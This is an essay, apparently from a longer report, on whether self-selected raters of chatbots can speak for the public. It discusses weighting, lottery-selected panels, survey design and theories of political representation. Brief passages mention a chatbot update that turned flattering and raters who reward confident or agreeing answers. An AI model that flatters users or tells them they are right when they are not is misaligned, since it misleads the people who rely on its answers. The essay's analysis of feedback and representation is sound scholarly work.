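The public log from Chatbot Arena includes each prompt's language and labels for qualities such as complexity, creativity and the need for specialist knowledge. Chen and colleagues explain that an AI model added the quality labels afterwards, applying the same criteria to every prompt, so a label means the same in 2023 as in 2024.

A researcher could use this information to weight the votes to match another product's mix of languages and tasks, if the product's developer published that mix in matching categories. The weights would sometimes be large. For example, to make Spanish prompts count for 10% of the total, each vote on a Spanish prompt would need about six times the average weight. Researchers still couldn't use the weighted votes to learn what older Spanish speakers prefer, because the log doesn't show which voters they are.

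#### Recruited raters

Researchers can weight recruited raters by any trait they have asked about, as Petrova and colleagues did when they matched HUMAINE's results to census data. It is less clear how much such weights improve a chatbot trained on the ratings.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested this with ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants. They trained several copies of small Llama models from Meta:

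- An unweighted copy learned from all the ratings as they stood.
- A weighted copy learned from the same ratings, with weights that made the raters more like US adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status.
- A panel copy learned only from 145 raters, whom a lottery had selected to meet quotas for those seven traits.

To compare the copies, the researchers used 75 principles for chatbots that about 1,000 American adults had helped write. They used GPT-5.2 to judge which answers to 3,000 questions best followed the principles. For the largest model, the weighted copy beat the unweighted one in 52% of comparisons, and the panel copy beat it in 62%.

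Sana and colleagues conclude that selecting a representative group works better than correcting the ratings afterwards. But the weights give each rater the same influence they would have on average across all the panels the lottery could draw. Both methods therefore aim for the same mix of people, so representativeness alone can't explain why the panel did better. Chance may have helped, since the team trained on only one panel. The panel copy also went through its much smaller set of ratings about 20 times, compared with twice for the unweighted copy. This repetition is a less likely explanation, because the panel copy kept its lead when the researchers shortened its training.

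Even the two-point gain from weighting may have another cause. The weighted copy counted each person equally before applying the demographic weights, while the unweighted copy gave more influence to people who had supplied more comparisons. The direction of the effect is encouraging, but the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better mix of ages or religions.

It also shows that matching several traits at once greatly shrinks the sample. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 members, about a tenth of the pool, and only 56 of them were in the US.

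### Collecting ratings that need less repair

Meng notes that reducing the correlation by 20% increases the effective sample size by more than half, because the effective sample size depends on the square of the correlation. Developers could try to reduce the correlation by changing how they ask for ratings.

A chatbot company could choose users at random and invite them to rate an answer, instead of waiting for them to press a button. If everyone responded, 400 ratings would give a margin of error of about five percentage points, whether the product had a million users or a billion. But most people would probably ignore the invitation, and if satisfied users were more likely to accept it, much of the original bias would return.

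The company would know whom it had invited, so it could follow up with those who hadn't replied. Suppose it invites 10,000 users, 1,000 reply, and 70% of those are satisfied. It then picks 300 of the other 9,000 at random and offers to pay them for replying. If all 300 reply and half are satisfied, the estimate for all users is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 50% = 52%, with a margin of error of about five points.

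In this invented example, the 300 follow-up answers count for nine-tenths of the result because they represent nine-tenths of the users. If 30 of the 300 people still didn't reply, and those 30 all had the same opinion, the error would grow by less than five points. With only the original 1,000 replies, the true figure could be almost anything.

A company could also use such a survey to correct the cheaper data from its ordinary feedback buttons. With a good estimate of how many users are satisfied, it could calculate how much more often dissatisfied users press a button and adjust for the difference. It would have to repeat the survey from time to time, since people's habits change.

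Arenas have no list of the public to sample from, but they could pay a survey firm to send randomly chosen adults to the site, then compare their votes with those of regular visitors. A few hundred of these adults would be too few to rank dozens of models, but enough to show whether the two groups disagree strongly about the leading ones.

A cap on votes per person would limit the influence of enthusiasts. The Xbox poll accepted at most one answer a day from each participant. In Chatbot Arena's early votes, counting no more than ten votes per voter code would reduce the busiest 1%'s share of the vote from 22% to about 4%. But a cap wouldn't bring in new voters, and it would be easy to evade because a voter who changes networks gets a new code.

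Stricter caps and better weights both require more information about individuals, which puts their privacy at risk. The eight traits in the Xbox poll divided the participants into groups averaging two people, although each trait looks harmless alone. If a chatbot company attached a profile like that to a conversation about an illness or a divorce, someone could work out who had written it. Sana and colleagues warn that demographic data can be misused, and recommend strong rules for handling it.

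Asking for these details can also create a new kind of self-selection, because people who don't want to give their religion or income may skip the question or decline to rate at all. A company could reduce both problems by asking only a small random sample of users, offering broad categories, and storing the answers separately from the conversations. But broad categories make weighting less accurate. If the oldest group is "55 or over", a 56-year-old office worker who uses a chatbot every day may stand in for people of 85.

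## Whether self-selected raters could speak for a public

Better sampling and careful weighting can help a company learn what the public prefers, but they don't entitle it to treat the result as the public's decision. Members of the public may share the raters' preferences without having agreed to let the raters choose for them.

### Report, estimate and mandate

Suppose 60% of the raters on a website prefer model A to model B. The site's owner could draw three conclusions:

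- **A report:** 60% of these raters preferred model A.
- **An estimate:** about 60% of the public would prefer model A.
- **A mandate:** the public has chosen model A, so everyone should get it.

Reporting what the raters prefer requires only an honest count. Estimating what the public prefers also requires raters whose preferences match the public's within a stated error. A mandate is authority to decide for others, and it must come from a process they have reason to accept.

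Even a perfect sample of raters would give only an accurate estimate of public opinion. If a flawless poll on the eve of an election puts a candidate at 60%, she still has to win the election before she can take office, because the people polled were describing their own opinions and nobody had agreed to treat the pollster's figures as a decision.

A candidate whom most adults didn't want can still win a mandate if enough of her opponents stay at home, because election law and long custom support the result. Chatbot ratings have no such support, so a company that claimed a mandate from them would have to show that the raters resemble the public and that the public has some reason to accept their choice.

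Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a related distinction by asking what a developer should do when it disagrees with its raters. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human judgments.) If the raters' job is to extend the developer's own judgment to more cases than its staff could review, the developer can overrule them. If they supply evidence, for example about what a community finds offensive, the developer should reconsider its view but can weigh their answers against other evidence. If they have authority, the developer has reason to follow their decision even if it still thinks they were wrong.

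Coyne thinks a lone rater has no authority to speak for a public. A group might have it, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has consented to their authority. OpenAI's early contractors met neither condition, and screening them for agreement with the company's researchers ruled out an independent public verdict. Coyne warns that a company could advertise its raters as independent while keeping control of the outcome. The raters would then seem responsible for harmful answers. Other philosophers call a similar maneuver "agency laundering".

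A panel can be well matched to a population without having a mandate to speak for it, as the lottery that Sana and colleagues ran on PRISM's participants shows. They describe the people it selected as a "democratic jury" for American adults. But these people had rated answers more than two years before the paper appeared, without knowing that anyone would treat them as a jury, and most of them didn't live in the United States. None of this matters much for comparing training methods, but such a panel is a poor basis for calling the resulting model democratic.

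### What makes someone a representative

Political theorists have argued for decades about when one person represents another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* treats Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) as the classic account. Pitkin distinguishes several meanings of representation. Representatives may be authorized, meaning that they gained their position through an accepted procedure such as an election. They may be accountable, meaning that the people they represent can reward or punish them. Or they may represent people descriptively, by resembling them.

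Sampling and weighting improve descriptive representation but don't affect the other two kinds. The public doesn't appoint the people who rate chatbot answers and can't dismiss them for choosing badly. Pitkin saw a tension between resemblance and accountability, because people can be held accountable for their actions but hardly for their characteristics. For example, a 70-year-old rater who prefers long answers hasn't failed in a duty to other 70-year-olds.

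Resembling people is also different from acting for them. Pitkin defines representation as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Saward (2006) quotes this definition in *The Representative Claim* before criticizing it. Someone who gives a recipe a thumbs-up is not acting on anyone else's behalf.

Saward objects that Pitkin takes the represented group and its interests as given, when would-be representatives do much to define them. In his view, representation is a claim someone makes to an audience that a person or thing stands for a group, and others may accept or reject it. Saward also distinguishes the actual people from the claim's portrayal of them. In the 2005 British election, for example, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the British people as deeply worried about immigration, and many voters did not accept that portrayal.

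In a 2025 post, LMArena wrote that its leaderboard was meant to show "which AI models people genuinely prefer". The company was presenting the leaderboard as representing "people" to an audience that includes AI developers and anyone choosing a chatbot. A visitor who votes for the funnier of two poems isn't claiming to speak for anyone else. Asking whether raters claim to speak for the public is therefore slightly misleading, because companies usually make that claim on their behalf.

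According to Saward, people can always "read back" a claim about them by asking, in effect, "Who are you to tell us what we want?" But claims can also silence the people they describe. A developer that already has a ranking of what "people" prefer has less reason to ask those who never voted.

Later, Saward argued in *Making Representations* that a claim to represent people gains some democratic legitimacy when the appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions, and that theorists shouldn't decide the matter for that constituency. AI companies are the wrong constituency for a claim about people in general, however much they value the leaderboard. Most people who will use the resulting chatbots have probably never heard of the site, so their silence doesn't count as acceptance. *Representation as claims-making* (2010) adds that Saward's emphasis on claims risks neglecting Pitkin's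 requirement that representatives respond to the people they represent. Even a widely accepted claim could fail to meet that requirement if its maker ignored complaints.

Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* examines people and organizations that speak for others without being elected. Montanaro doesn't think the lack of an election settles whether they can do so legitimately, since Martin Luther King Jr. also spoke for many people who had never voted for him. The book distinguishes the people a representative claims to speak for from the people who can authorize that representative and demand accountability. The musician Bono, for example, claims to represent Africans harmed by poverty and disease, but seeks authorization from the members of ONE, an organization he co-founded. If few of those members are the Africans he speaks for, he may still help those Africans, but he doesn't represent them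 in a recognizably democratic way.

On a comparison arena, visitors vote, companies pay for evaluations, and the claim to represent people extends to a much larger public. These groups overlap little. Montanaro would also ask about the effects of such representation, because unelected representatives can help people whom elections serve badly. De Wilde, Vik and colleagues likewise argue in *How unelected representatives are reshaping democracy* that activists such as Greta Thunberg can make citizens feel represented, particularly in marginalized groups.

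Arenas do a little of this, since some of their votes probably come from countries where OpenAI doesn't operate. But Montanaro warns that self-appointed representatives can undermine equality when they speak for people whom those in power already serve well. The founders say early arena voters were mainly hobbyists and researchers. AI companies needed little help to hear from these groups.

### The case for letting raters decide

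The best argument for giving ratings some authority begins with elections. In most democracies, people choose whether to vote, and those who do are not a representative sample. Lijphart (1998), in *The Problem of Low and Unequal Voter Turnout*, gives the example of the Netherlands, which abolished compulsory voting in 1970. In 1967, turnout ranged from 93% in the least educated group to about 97% in the most educated. In the first election after the change, it was about 70% in the two least educated groups and 87% in the most educated. The winners of New York City's 1996 school board elections took office even though turnout was only 5%.

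Rating is also open to people whom elections exclude. A Kenyan student can give ChatGPT a thumbs-down even though she can't vote for the American politicians who regulate OpenAI. Of the users Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed, 77% reported no barriers to using ChatGPT or giving feedback, although the sample favored people who already did both.

Users also have relevant knowledge and a personal stake. A person who asks a chatbot to explain a tax form knows better than the chatbot's developer whether the explanation made sense, and bears the consequences if it didn't.

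Ignoring the ratings would probably leave the decisions to a developer's employees and the contractors they choose, rather than to the public. Millions of self-selected users might seem a clear improvement on OpenAI's 40 early contractors.

### How rating differs from voting

The comparison with elections is weakest on equality. A citizen who stays at home gives up one vote, and her neighbor can't cast it. Lijphart recalls that John Stuart Mill wanted to give better-educated citizens extra votes, an idea that democracies now reject. An arena that doesn't limit how many votes each person can cast gives extra votes to people with spare time and a strong interest in AI.

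Voters also know what they are deciding, because a ballot names the candidates and the office. But the Meta AI users who gave hearts weren't asking for more goodbyes. Even raters with clear instructions may respond to something other than what they were asked to judge. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were, and other work in which people preferred answers that agreed with them. A developer could then take a high rating as a sign of accuracy when the rater was responding to confidence or flattery.

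The wording of the question matters too. Coyne points out that OpenAI told its contractors to check whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standard to apply. One contractor could have followed company policy, another their own conscience, and a third what they thought most people believed. Adding up their answers would not produce a decision on any one question, because they would have been answering different questions.

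Elections also let voters remove the people they chose. Raters have no similar power over a developer's managers, and often can't take back a rating. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, ChatGPT's users could not change their feedback after submitting it in 2023. Of 152 people who had written comments, only 11% reported any follow-up from OpenAI. Users can switch to another chatbot, and some people consider consumer choice a better justification than voting, but users who leave have no say over how the old product affects others.

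Opening feedback to all users doesn't make participation equal. Lijphart cites an argument that difficult voter registration works like the old property and literacy tests, because it mostly keeps poorer citizens from voting. A feedback button that experienced users find and others miss has a similar but milder effect.

The argument that developers would otherwise decide alone is harder to dismiss. But developers keep most of their control even when they use ratings. Meta's team, for example, decided how much hearts should count in training without a user vote. Arena likewise decides which models its visitors see most often, favoring new ones and those with the most votes. Ratings are better than no feedback because they can inform such choices and sometimes embarrass a company into changing them, but the company still makes the decision.

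### What unequal turnout implies

Unequal turnout is a recognized fault of elections, so it doesn't excuse unequal participation in ratings. Lijphart supports compulsory voting because unequal participation means unequal influence, and he notes that the inequality grows as fewer people take part. If so, ratings should be more skewed than most elections, because fewer people rate than vote. After the Netherlands ended compulsory voting, the most educated citizens were about 1.2 times as likely to vote as the least educated. Americans under 30 are nearly three times as likely to use a chatbot as those aged 65 or over, and that gap doesn't include any difference in how often users rate.

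Some American surveys have found that non-voters have much the same political preferences as voters. Lijphart doubts these results, because people who have never been drawn into politics may not have worked out what they want. He suggests asking randomly chosen citizens after they have had time to discuss the issues. People who don't use chatbots may likewise have no view on how long an answer should be until they have read a few.

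But if the surveys are right and non-voters agree with voters, an estimate based on the votes would be accurate. It would still fall short of a mandate, partly because influence would be unequal. Politicians would have more reason to please the groups that vote, and non-voters would have less protection if their interests later diverged.

Requiring people to rate chatbots would be harder to justify than requiring them to vote. Lijphart argues that non-voters are free riders, who enjoy the benefits of democracy without contributing to it. Users who never rate also benefit from other people's ratings, but they have no civic duty to the company and may already pay it for a subscription. Requiring a rating before a chat could continue would also produce many careless ratings and still leave out non-users.

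Encouraging people to take part can even make the skew worse. In an article for Qatar Tribune (2021), a political scientist describes reassessing 24 experiments that had raised turnout in American elections. On average, the experiments had increased inequality in who voted, because they worked best on people much like those who already voted. A company that reminds users to rate its chatbot may likewise make its raters less representative.

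Defenders of ratings can fairly reply that this comparison idealizes elections. Montanaro notes that a single vote has to cover a party's whole platform, and that some systems give power to a party most voters opposed. Shoemaker (2024) argues in *Democratic Equality and the Elected Avatars of the People* that electing representatives makes ordinary citizens their political inferiors. Unlike a single vote, ratings can record reactions to thousands of specific answers every day.

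That detail makes ratings more informative than an election, but not more binding. The faults of elections also don't justify a process that lacks their main safeguards. A more promising reply is that those safeguards are excessive for small matters, such as the length of a paragraph. How much authority raters need depends on what a developer wants to decide with their ratings and who else would be affected.

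### People who are affected but don't use chatbots

A common principle in democratic theory is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this principle to AI systems that influence loans, university admissions and the political content people see. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) gives the example of a program that helps doctors diagnose or treat cancer. Doctors and data scientists have relevant expertise and power over the program, but patients should take part too, because a wrong result could kill them.

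Chatbots also affect people who never see the conversation. A landlord may use one to write a threatening letter to a tenant, or a student may ask for help with a cruel joke about a classmate. Only the landlord and the student can rate the answer, and they may rate it highly because it will hurt. Users rated some of the conversations in which Claude wrote personal messages for them to send unusually highly, but the recipients could not give ratings.

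But the principle is hard to apply. Chatbots affect jobs, schools, electricity demand and the news, so a strict reading would give almost everyone in the world a say in almost every decision. It would also include children and people not yet born, who can't take part.

Who is affected can also depend on what the company decides. Offering legal advice in Kenya, for example, would affect many Kenyans, while not offering it would affect few. So the company can't first list the people affected and then ask them to decide. It could consult everyone whom any of the options might affect, but that group would again be enormous.

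The principle also doesn't specify how much say each person should have. Someone who could lose a job has more at stake than someone who finds a chatbot's jokes annoying, but weighting votes by stake would require somebody to measure the stakes. A strong interest isn't always a good reason for influence either, since scammers are among the people most affected by a ban on writing scam emails.

Some theorists would give people a say only in decisions that bind them, as laws do. This narrower rule makes the group easier to define, but a chatbot's settings don't bind anyone in that way, so the tenant would have no say under it. The broader principle is more useful here, mainly for noticing who is missing. When the likely harm falls on people outside the conversation, a company shouldn't treat its users' approval as sufficient.

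### Decisions that raters could settle

Coyne recommends that developers split what they ask raters into separate questions and decide what role raters should have in each. The case for letting self-selected raters decide is strongest when a choice mainly affects the reader, is easy to judge from the answer, and can be reversed if it proves unpopular.

Reply length meets all three conditions. If most users prefer shorter replies to simple questions, a developer can reasonably make shorter replies the default. The developer needs no public mandate for this and can let the minority choose longer replies. An individual setting is often better than a vote because people with different tastes don't have to accept the same outcome.

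Users can mostly decide for themselves what tone they want, such as formal or cheerful. But a warm tone can turn into flattery, as it did in a 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew, and people enjoy flattery even when it misleads them. Raters could therefore decide how friendly a chatbot sounds, but not whether it tells people they are right when they aren't.

Whether a chatbot's answer is accurate doesn't depend on what raters prefer. A thumbs-down can alert a developer to a possible mistake, and one careful complaint can be more useful than many thumbs-up. But the developer needs someone who can check the facts to find out whether the complaint is correct.

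Raters' preferences are a much less suitable guide for answers to contested political questions. If two-thirds of raters prefer an answer that favors legal abortion, a different group might reverse the result. Even an accurately measured national majority wouldn't justify giving one side's answer to everyone, including people in other countries. A developer could still use ratings in a more limited way, by asking supporters and opponents whether an answer describes their own position fairly and revising it if either group says no.

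Self-selected ratings are least suitable for setting safety limits. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison will dislike a refusal, but the intended victim will never see it. Ordinary raters dislike refusals too, as PRISM's scores showed, so a developer that let ratings decide would face steady pressure to loosen its limits. The developer should still read complaints about refusals, because some will come from nurses asking about overdoses or novelists writing about crime, and these can show where a limit is too broad.

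### What would strengthen the claim

A company could meet some of the missing conditions by counting each person equally, stating the question in advance, and explaining what would follow from each result. Coyne suggests asking directly whether a system should be unable to produce a certain answer, instead of whether the answer is offensive. A rater might find a joke offensive and still think a chatbot should be able to tell it.

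The company would also have to commit to accepting the result before seeing it. If it could ignore a result it disliked, the ratings would be no more than a poll. Coyne thinks a developer could delegate some of its authority to raters, much as governments sometimes create agencies that make decisions independently.

People outside the group also need a way to object. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as the public's recognition that someone is exercising power rightfully, and proposes asking whether people know whom to petition when rules should change. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that citizens who helped write the principles for AI systems may be better able to hold companies to them. Both proposals allow for public disagreement, provided that people who object to a decision can find out how it was made and try to change it.

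All these reforms are compatible with self-selection, and together they would make rating much more like a low-turnout election. That might be enough for choosing between two default tones. For decisions with serious effects on others, the company would also need to choose participants at random from the affected population, including non-users, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do. People could still decline, but enthusiasts could no longer take part without being invited.

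Public ownership can provide some accountability even when raters choose themselves. France's culture ministry helps to run compar:IA, and French voters can eventually replace the government responsible for it. But only the ministry is accountable in this way. The site's raters are still volunteers, and because Termignon and colleagues collect no personal details about them, French citizens can't find out whether people like themselves took part.
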